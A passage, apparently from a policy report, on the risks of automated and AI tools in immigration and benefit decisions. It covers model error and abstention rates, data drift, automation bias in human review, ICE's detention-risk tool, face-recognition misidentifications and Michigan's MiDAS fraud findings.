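| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | About 50% | About 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | About 63% | About 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | About 83% | About 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answered only half of the questions, with an error rate of 4%. Argon is more useful to a caseworker who can look up the missing answers, but its error rate is still eight times what a 99.5% threshold allows.

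These questions test difficult factual recall, so the results do not show how often the models would misread an asylum file. They do show that models can have low rates of guessing, but that newer models may not. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's in October. An authority that replaces its model should therefore test abstention again, using questions from its own work that cannot be answered from the documents.

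### When the past stops being a guide

A system with excellent calibration on past cases can become badly wrong when the world changes. The UK granted protection to 98% of Syrian applicants at the initial decision in the year to June 2025 and to 10% in the following year, according to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026). After the Assad regime fell in December 2024, the Home Office paused decisions on Syrian claims until July 2025, as an earlier edition of the statistics explains.

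Suppose a developer had trained a model on the earlier decisions and tested it on other cases from the same year. A model that predicted a grant for every Syrian, with 98% confidence, would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The next year, the model would have made the same prediction, still with 98% confidence, but it would have matched the official decision in only 10% of cases. An applicant's age, home town and account of past persecution would not necessarily have shown that the government had fallen.

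A conformal guarantee would have failed too, because the new cases came from a different population than the old ones. Prediction sets containing only "grant" would have matched 98% of decisions in the first year, well above a 90% target, but only 10% in the second.

Retraining on the new decisions would bring the opposite risk. The model would learn that officials refuse nine out of ten Syrians, and might find some types of applicant whom they had always refused. If Syria became more dangerous again, the model could still recommend refusals with high confidence when more people needed protection, and wrongful refusals could cause irreversible harm.

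The newest decisions are also the least likely to be final. For claims made between 2007 and 2022, appeals and reconsiderations raised the grant rate by an average of 20 percentage points. A developer should therefore train on each claim's latest outcome. But asylum appeals now take more than a year on average, so the corrected outcomes arrive long after conditions have changed.

Syria is an extreme case, but grant rates for other nationalities also changed quickly. The rate for Pakistanis fell from 46% to 25% in the year to June 2026. The Home Office had earlier reported a fall from 51% to 34% for Afghans in the year to December 2025. It notes that staffing, policy and the order in which it decides cases can all affect the overall rate. A model's training data can therefore become out of date even if nothing has changed in the applicants' countries.

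The Home Office's pause on Syrian decisions was a form of abstention, and any automated tool needs an equivalent. When officials pause decisions for a country or replace their guidance on it, the tool should abstain on that country's cases until it passes a test on new ones. Passing that test could take a long time. EIN reports that Syrian claims fell by 73% to 1,398 people in the year to June 2026, so 600 checked refusals would be more than two-fifths of a year's claimants.

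## Making human review catch errors

Governments often defend an automated tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The official is supposed to notice when the tool is wrong and consider facts it does not have. This review protects people only if officials can find the mistakes and their agency wants them corrected.

### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for a human role. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume people can check algorithms reliably, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

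Much of the evidence on human review concerns automation bias, which takes two forms. An official may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, even with explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations can worsen it by leading people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

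Police in London were biased towards accepting matches from a live facial recognition system. When they checked the matches, they judged them correct at three times the true rate. If a fifth of the matches were correct, for example, officers would have accepted three-fifths of all matches, including at least half of the wrong ones.

People also reject good advice. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent disagreement with a tool therefore does not prove that reviewers are careful.

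Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe. They can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief said the software had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation".

A Wisconsin case shows a contradiction in some of these rules. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may change a sentence, and in that case the court needed to know whether it was accurate.

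### Replies to Green

Green acknowledges some evidence that human oversight can help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. Some experiments have found that people make better use of an algorithm if they record a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts that it could fully solve the problem.

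Human reviewers can catch many of a tool's errors and still leave more wrongful decisions than officials would make without the tool. Suppose officials working alone would make 40 wrongful decisions in 1,000 cases. A tool makes 100 wrong recommendations in the same cases, and reviewers catch half of them. Having these reviewers is better than having none, because they prevent 50 wrongful decisions, but the 50 that remain are 10 more than the officials would have made alone. In this case, the authority should keep its reviewers and drop the tool.

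Green's evidence may also apply less well to newer tools. Much of it concerns predictions that a judge cannot check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A caseworker can compare an AI-written interview summary with the transcript, which should make mistakes easier to find. However, a thorough comparison takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

Green would still allow some government algorithms and keep people involved in decisions. Before using a particular tool, an agency would have to publish evidence that its staff can oversee the tool and that it improves their decisions, and then obtain public approval. The Home Office's 2024 pilot could not have provided this evidence because caseworkers never saw the summaries that specialists had judged faulty.

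### The American detention tool

The Risk Classification Assessment shows what can happen when an agency prefers the harsher outcome. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for deportation, introduced this scoring formula nationwide in January 2013. Officers ask dozens of questions, which can take 30 minutes or more, according to a complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The formula combines the answers with database records to rate the danger a person poses to the public and the risk that they will abscond.

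The tool originally had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or no recommendation. A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

Detention also makes it harder to contest a deportation. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) cites a study of 1.2 million deportation cases in which 14% of detained people had a lawyer, compared with 66% of those not detained.

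Supervisors had to explain any disagreement with the tool, but they did not have to look at the factors behind its recommendation. In February 2013, they still overrode it 25% of the time. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76%. Part of this gap came from cases where the tool made no recommendation.

ICE judged its risk assessment tool by how often supervisors overrode it, so it changed the tool to agree with them. In January 2014, it lowered the maximum score for a low-risk rating, and two traffic offences within five years became enough to make someone a medium risk. Evans and Koulish, who obtained the internal records after suing the government, found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people rated low risk had committed new crimes after release.

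The override rate fell from nearly 22% in the tool's first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes, according to government figures in Boing Boing (2018). That drop does not by itself show that the tool had become more accurate.

The supervisors also seem to have missed a legal error. The tool's code treated detention as mandatory for people who had violated a protection order, although Congress had not required it. Evans and Koulish estimate that this may have wrongly denied thousands of people the chance of bond. The tool's results were hidden from immigration judges and the detained people's lawyers, who might have noticed the mistake.

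### Removing the option to release

In February 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. It could still recommend release for people rated low risk on both measures. After President Trump took office in January 2017, supervisors in New York increasingly overrode those recommendations. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that the override rate for people who posed a low risk to the public rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May.

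In June 2017, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release, though supervisors could still release people. The override rate quickly fell. The Department of Homeland Security told Quartz that it had made the change to follow an executive order (*US border agents hacked their "risk assessment" system to recommend detention*).

In a later lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, the judge (Hellerstein, 2020) set out the plaintiffs' figures for people in New York whom the tool rated low risk on both measures.

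| Final decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

The loss of the release option explains only part of the change. Koulish and Evans report that the share of this low-risk group in detention without bond had already risen from 35% in 2014 to about 67% after the February 2015 changes. Supervisors had also begun to reject release recommendations before ICE removed them, so the new version of the tool formalised what its human reviewers were already doing.

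ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. A senior official said officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charge. Those criminal histories could help explain a high overall detention rate, but they are a weaker explanation for the detention of people ICE's own tool classified as low risk.

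Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and in March 2020 he ordered the New York office to return to individual assessments. The government appealed but withdrew the appeal that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. A 2022 settlement required ICE to consider release in every case, train its officers, document each assessment and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022).

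In March 2025, those lawyers alleged that ICE had broken the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. If that is accurate, training and paperwork had not given detainees a real chance of release. The tool still appeared in the government's records that November, when a court filing, *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), listed its results for detained people.

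### The UK's enforcement tool

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should do next in a migrant's case. IPIC applies fixed rules to existing records and returns a list of cases in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", does no profiling and has no targets for acceptances or rejections.

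Privacy International, which filed the *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), obtained manuals and training guides for IPIC, one of these tools. The training materials refer to recommendations about removals, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. According to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

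The Home Office could have a good reason to ask officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, because the explanations can reveal a faulty rule. But this also makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. If an explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 recommendations a day has an extra hour of work. The shorter time limit for reconsidering an accepted recommendation is harder to justify, because acceptance can lead to someone's removal. Officials should have at least as long to reconsider an acceptance as a rejection.

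This design creates a risk of automation bias, but it isn't evidence of how often officials accept wrong recommendations. ICE's supervisors also had to explain their disagreements, and they still overrode a quarter of the tool's recommendations, though they were often following their local office's policy. A British caseworker who doubts a recommendation may have no such policy to rely on.

The public cannot easily check IPIC's rules either. In November 2024, the ICO upheld the Home Office's decision to withhold parts of them to protect immigration controls (ICO, *Home Office*, 2024). Open Rights Group listed IPIC among the tools still in use in October 2026. Without revealing the rules, the Home Office could publish how often officials accept each type of recommendation and how often later checks find that they were wrong to do so.

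### Training a system to defer

A system usually passes a case to an official when its own confidence is low. This does not help if the official is even less accurate than the system in such cases. Learning to defer is a training method that also takes the official's accuracy into account.

For a case *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model is right and *h*(*x*) the probability that the official is right. Let *c* be the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the harm from a wrong decision. Leaving the case to the model has an expected loss of 1 − *m*(*x*), and passing it to the official has an expected loss of 1 − *h*(*x*) + *c*. The system should therefore pass the case to the official if *h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > *c*.

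Suppose an authority has 500 simple claims and 500 complex ones, and its officials have time to decide only 500. The model is right in 90% of the simple claims and 70% of the complex ones, while officials are right in 97% and 60%. If the model sends officials the complex claims because it is less confident about them, 450 + 300 = 750 decisions will be correct. If it sends them the simple claims instead, 485 + 350 = 835 will be correct.

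The second arrangement is more accurate, but it leaves the model to decide 500 complex claims and get 150 of them wrong, which would be unacceptable for asylum. It is safer to use the method to choose between officials, for example by sending claims from one country to the staff who have decided such claims most accurately.

To train such a system, a developer needs past cases that include the evidence, a decision that an official made without seeing the model's answer, and the correct answer. In asylum cases, usually nobody learns the correct answer. If the developer uses the official's decision instead, the official will always appear to be right. The system then cannot learn where officials make mistakes, and the model can never appear better than they are.

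Appeal results only partly solve the problem. Suppose officials refuse 200 applicants who speak fluent English and 200 who need an interpreter, and 60 refusals in each group are wrong. If 50 of the fluent speakers win an appeal but only 10 of the others do, the recorded error rates will be 25% and 5%, although the true rate is 30% for both. The system would then rate officials as more reliable when an applicant needs an interpreter, and would defer to them too often in those cases.

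Expert reviews of a random sample of decisions would avoid this distortion, but the developer would also have to update the data as staff change. Tuckett found high turnover at the Home Office, so last year's results may describe people who no longer work there.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

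Article 14 requires more than an official's signature on the decision. But it does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. An authority could therefore meet many of the requirements on paper and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. An authority may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These include some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

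A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each misses 20% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If the same blurred photographs mislead them both, they could still both miss close to 20%. The second reviewer should therefore not know what the first decided.

The EU's highest court set a standard without such an exception in an earlier case, its 2017 review of a plan to share air passengers' data with Canada. According to Chatham House, the court said that someone must re-examine every automated match individually, by non-automated means, before authorities take action that harms the passenger.

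### Requirements an authority can test

An authority can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting errors in their work. A manager could copy closed cases, remove an important fact from the summary or change the recommendation, and mix the copies into the reviewers' normal cases. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, they would probably catch between 71% and 87% of errors of the same kind.

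Some test cases should contain no mistake, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The errors should also be about as common and as hard to spot as real ones, because reviewers who see many obvious mistakes may become more alert than they are in their normal work.

Override rates are easier to collect but much less informative. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers in the first office reject 40 of the wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, while reviewers in the second reject 5 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but the first lets 10 wrong recommendations through and the second lets 45 through.

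The table gives a test for each requirement and the evidence that it helps.

| Requirement | How to test it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per case | Time some complete reviews and compare them with the time staff have | Strong practical reason, but no proven minimum |
| Access to the source evidence | Check whether reviewers can find the passage behind each claim in a summary | Necessary for finding omissions, but does not ensure that people look |
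| A view before seeing the output | Record the reviewer's first answer before showing the tool's | Some experiments show better decisions |
| Equal effort to accept or reject | Compare the reasons, steps and time limits for both | Plausible, but IPIC's design does not show the size of the effect |
| Planted errors | Measure the shares of wrong and correct advice that reviewers reject | Directly measures detection, but does not improve it by itself |
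| Published override rates | Show the direction of overrides and the results of later checks | ICE's tool shows that the rate alone can mislead |

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's output has the best experimental support. However, it conflicts with some of the reasons for using AI, because a caseworker would have to read the transcript before seeing the AI's summary.

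### How many reviewers this takes

Suppose an AI tool recommends 1,000 adverse decisions a month, and a reviewer spends two hours on each. Reading the interview transcript takes 72 minutes, roughly what Home Office caseworkers spent without a summary. We assume another 28 minutes for other evidence, 5 to record a first view, and 15 to compare that view with the tool's recommendation and write reasons.

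The authority also plants 50 test cases and has a second person review 100 of the real ones. The monthly workload is therefore

(1,000 + 50 + 100) × 2 = 2,300 hours.

If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work after leave, training and meetings, the authority needs 20 reviewers.

With only five reviewers, the authority has 600 hours a month for review. Even if it drops the second reviews, each case gets about 34 minutes, less than half the time needed to read the transcript. Reviewers would have to rely on the tool, however well trained they were. If the authority cannot hire more people, it should limit the tool to about 260 recommendations a month, the number that five reviewers can check properly.

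## Checking an identity or fraud match before deporting someone

Reviewers with plenty of time can still get a case wrong if they are reading someone else's record. Deportation often starts when software matches a face, voice or name to a record and an official acts on the match. The software may pick the wrong person, or it may link the right person to a record that gives no good reason to deport them.

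### How a face search produces a wrong name

Software at a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport, whereas a one-to-many search compares a new photo with every photo in a database. The search software converts each face into a list of numbers, gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and returns the records that score above a threshold. Without a threshold, it returns the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If the person has no photo in the database, any match it returns is false.

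Let *f* be the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of *N* photos is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, or roughly *Nf* when this is small.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms, comparing them at a threshold that gives a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database. With a database of 1.6 million people, *f* is then about one in 530 million. At that setting, the leading algorithms miss well under 1% of the people who are in the database when the photos are good mugshots. NIST chose 0.3% to make comparisons fair, so it is not the error rate of any app used on the street.

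Suppose officers scan 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 have no photo in the database. The table shows how many of those 20,000 would get someone else's name.

| Search | Chance of a wrong name | People wrongly named |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's threshold, 1.6 million photos | 0.3% | 60 |
| Same threshold, 200 million photos | About 31% | About 6,300 |
| No threshold, closest face always returned | 100% | 20,000 |

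The second row is too pessimistic for a well-run system. Its operator would raise the threshold for a larger database, and some algorithms adjust their scores for database size automatically. But a higher threshold makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

Field photographs make the search harder because an officer's phone may capture someone who is turning away, wearing a hat or standing in the dark, while a mugshot shows a still face from the front in even light. NIST also tests algorithms on kiosk photos, where people often look down or stand partly out of the frame, and the algorithms do much worse on these. Poor photos mainly cause missed matches, but they endanger the person scanned when an officer who needs an answer accepts a weak candidate.

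In a 2019 study of one-to-one face comparisons, NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers have used a face-scanning phone app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in its list of AI systems, explains that the app captures faces, fingerprints and identity documents and sends them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's matching systems, which use technology from the Japanese company NEC, then return "possible matches". The department intends the app to confirm identities quickly when officers have little information and would otherwise have to consult several systems. A fast and accurate check can also help someone stopped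 by mistake, because officers can release her without taking her to an office.

User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* show that ICE's app draws on records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and individual states. An officer may see a person's name, nationality, possible visa overstay and any deportation order, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide from the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law.

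An officer using ICE's facial recognition app photographs the person's face first, and the app offers a fingerprint search if the face produces no match, according to a privacy document summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. A false face match can therefore end the search before the officer checks fingerprints, which are more reliable. 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot refuse a scan and that the department keeps their photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

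Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes a complaint in which Illinois and Chicago say officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. The known errors come from individual cases, so nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate.

The best-documented error happened in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. ICE had detained a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A-, and an officer scanned her face with a facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites testimony from a CBP official indicating that both names were wrong. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would provide certainty, according to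 Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. ICE moved her to a detention centre in another state the same day and released her after her lawyers went to court.

ICE officials reportedly told the House Homeland Security Committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. This account comes from Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, as quoted in Davis Vanguard's opinion piece *Face Recognition and the ‘Trump Terror’* (2025). If his account is accurate, it contradicts the department's own description of the results as possible matches.

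The numbers are another reason not to call a match definitive. In the first row of the table, the app would misidentify 60 people and, if it found everyone in the database, correctly identify 80,000. Only about one match in 1,300 would be wrong, so officers could reasonably trust the app in general. But the 60 are the people most likely to object and produce documents. If all 60 did so, along with 240 correctly identified people, some with forged papers, one in five of those objecting would be right. A birth certificate should therefore make an officer much less confident in the match.

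The department has replied that the app does not scrape social media or use publicly available data, according to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026). This answers a privacy concern but does not explain the two wrong names in Oregon. DHS has also described the matching threshold as deliberately high, which would be a relevant defence if it published the threshold and the resulting error rates.

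ICE now wants local police to use similar technology. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than 1,000 local agencies could get an app that searches hundreds of millions of images to check immigration status. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objected that police have no training for such decisions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an earlier CBP app for local police shows the officer an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. This keeps personal data off the officer's phone, but it also means the officer can't see how weak a match might be.

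The courts have not settled how much weight to give a match. In February 2026, Kasubhai temporarily barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon without first assessing whether the person was likely to escape. The order does not ban the app. The government appealed in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* still listed the case as active in November.

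Moore (2026) reported that Illinois and Chicago had asked another court to stop the face scans and several other enforcement tactics. The judge dismissed their case because they had filed too late and had not shown they were entitled to sue, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). They have until 1 February 2027 to file again.

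### The English-test recordings

Voice recognition caused a similar problem in the UK's English-test case, in which the testing company ETS classed 97% of UK tests as invalid or questionable. ETS called a test "invalid" if its listeners had confirmed a voice match, and "questionable" if there was no confirmed match but the test came from a centre with many invalid ones. A student could therefore come under suspicion because of where she sat the test.

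The Home Office acted directly against people with invalid results but generally let those with questionable results attend an interview or take another test. By the end of 2016 it had refused or cancelled nearly 36,000 visas.

The National Audit Office found in 2019 that the Home Office had acted without the expertise to check ETS's results. The auditors thought widespread cheating was likely, partly because of an unusual pattern of marks, but they could not estimate how many innocent people ETS had accused.

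In 2016 an expert engaged by the Home Office estimated that fewer than 1% of the voice matches were false. An error rate of 1% would mean about 337 of the 33,663 invalid results were wrong. The estimate covers only mistakes in comparing voices. If ETS attached the wrong recording to a candidate's name, the software could correctly recognise a professional impostor's voice and still lead the Home Office to accuse an innocent student.

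This possibility makes the recordings hard to interpret. Suppose a student listens to the clip under her name and hears a stranger. The Home Office can argue that the stranger took the test for her, and she can argue that the clip belongs to another candidate. The clip fits both accounts, so if no data ties the file to a candidate, the tribunal needs evidence about the day of the test, such as testimony from someone who travelled with her.

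The Upper Tribunal gave the ETS evidence more weight in 2022 than in 2016. In 2016 it found many weaknesses in the evidence and decided that the evidence only just required an answer from the two students appealing. The tribunal believed the students and allowed their appeals. In 2022, after hearing more about the fraud and ETS's methods, it called the evidence "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone whose test ETS attributed to an impostor.

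The 2022 ruling is a serious objection to treating every match as weak evidence. A match can be strong evidence when other facts support it, such as convictions for organised cheating at the same test centre. But those facts show that cheating happened at the centre and do not identify everyone who cheated. A student can still win if the tribunal believes her account, and she needs a hearing to give it.

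### The student records

The American student-record case involved a database match and no AI. In spring 2025, ICE staff ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database, and got about 6,400 hits. A DHS official later described the exercise in court. That spring, ICE terminated more than 4,700 records in SEVIS, the system that tracks foreign students' permission to study, although some terminations may have had causes other than the match.

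A hit showed only that the database held an entry under a student's name, not that a court had convicted the student or that the offence was grounds for ending their status. Under US immigration rules, a conviction breaches student status if the crime was violent and carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Suguru Onda, a Japanese doctoral student in Utah, lost his record although his known offences were speeding tickets and a fishing citation that prosecutors had dropped. In cases like his, the search could lead to the wrong decision even if it identified the right person.

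Immediately after the terminations, universities told some students to stop working or attending classes, and other students left the country because they feared detention. The government argued that ending a SEVIS record did not in itself end a student's lawful status, but the students could not safely rely on this.

Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in many states ordered ICE to restore records temporarily. On 25 April 2025, government lawyers announced that ICE would restore the terminated records while it wrote a new policy. In May a federal judge in California barred the government, nationwide and for the duration of the case, from arresting the affected students or ending their status on the same basis. Restoring the records within weeks could not make up for the missed classes or bring back every student who had left.

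ICE had little need to hurry. At 15 minutes each, reading the records behind the 6,400 hits would have taken 1,600 hours, or about three weeks for 15 staff working seven hours a day. The students were enrolled at known universities, so ICE could have found most of them after the check, and it could have started with the entries that suggested violence.

### What to check before acting

These cases support treating a match as a lead, which can justify further investigation but not an arrest or removal by itself. In November 2026, a Kentucky judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match, continue his lawsuit against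 a detective. The police department's own policy already treated matches as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. The ruling concerns a criminal arrest, so it does not directly bind ICE in civil immigration cases.

Officers who treat a match as a lead can still ask questions, examine documents and take fingerprints, though they can fairly object that a person on the street may walk away and never be found again. One ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. If each check took ten minutes, eight checks would take 80 minutes. The team would lose that time and might make fewer arrests, but this is a small harm compared with deporting the wrong person.

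If the match points to someone wanted for a violent crime, the case is more urgent. Officers may have good reason to hold the person while they check, if the law allows it. That does not justify deporting the person before the check is complete, because custody mostly removes the risk that they will disappear, and an official can compare fingerprints and call a relative or a lawyer while they are held.

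A second piece of evidence, like a second reviewer, helps only if it could expose a mistake in the first. Searching again with the same photo may repeat the error. ETS's two listeners heard the same recording, so neither could tell whether ETS had filed it under the wrong name. In Woodburn, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, but the number plate could not show who was driving, and the officers had not confirmed it.

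Fingerprints are a better check on a face match because a poor photo or a similar-looking stranger does not affect them. ICE could require a fingerprint search after every face match that might lead to an arrest, instead of offering one mainly when the face search fails. But fingerprints identify only people whose prints are on file. Someone born in the United States may have no prints on file, so officers must not treat an empty result as a sign that she is in the country unlawfully. Even a correct match can lead to an out-of-date record, such as one made before the person became a citizen.

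Officers should also show the person the match. Someone who sees the photo and name on the screen can explain that the photo shows her cousin or that a court cancelled the deportation order. This takes a minute or two and may save the officers hours. Officers can protect the privacy of the person in the record by leaving out the address and family details. Showing the match could reveal an investigation or help someone invent a story to fit the record. If officers have a specific reason to fear this, they could delay showing the match, but the person and her lawyer should see it before any removal.

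The person's response should go into the file, along with every search that failed or returned a different name. Suppose an officer runs three searches and gets two different names and then no match. If he records only the first result, a judge will see what looks like a clear identification. A complete file would show the judge that the app's results were inconsistent.

The app could save most of this automatically, including the time, the score and the candidates it returned. The officer would need to add only the contrary evidence, such as a birth certificate or an interview in fluent English. Keeping more data about innocent people is a fair concern, especially since the department already stores photos for 15 years. The department could delete the photos of people it has cleared much sooner and keep only an anonymous record that the search was wrong, which it would need to calculate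 an error rate.

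## Proving the case before stopping a benefit

People can also lose their income because of a wrong match. Benefit agencies compare what claimants report with wage, tax, travel or property records. A mismatch may mean the agency has paid someone too much, or that a record is incomplete or belongs to somebody else. In several large schemes, agencies treated a mismatch as proof of overpayment and left the recipient to disprove it, often after payments had stopped.

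The side with the burden of proof loses if there is too little evidence. A claimant who misses a letter keeps her payment if the agency has the burden, but can lose it if the burden is hers, even if she was entitled to the payment all along.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the fixed rules the system applied. When employers' wage reports did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and if she missed the deadline, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give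 false information.

MiDAS then billed the person for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in her online account ten months after her benefits had ended, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and ignoring its letters because she was no longer claiming benefits.

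The agency's consultants had recommended that the form include a warning not to treat it as voluntary, and that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions. The agency left out the warning and let the software make many of the findings alone.

In 2016 the state re-examined some of the 53,633 automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% of those were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 out of 22,427. A fuller review, described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases,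 so the gap does not show how many errors they prevented.

These rates measure wrong findings of fraud, not of overpayment. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. However, an interim review gives reason to doubt some of the overpayments too. In 72% of the reversals it covered, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed such cases unless it could get weekly figures from the employer, which it often could not. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the agency had no proof. In another 15% of the reversals, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new.

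Appeals would not have uncovered the scale of the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But only 4,955 fraud cases from this period went through an appeal. The other 62,784, about 93% of the total, would have stayed closed without the mass review.

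The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). In 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed money (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). A court approved a further $20 million in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then a state Supreme Court ruling had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 claimed (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*).

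### How Robodebt invented debts

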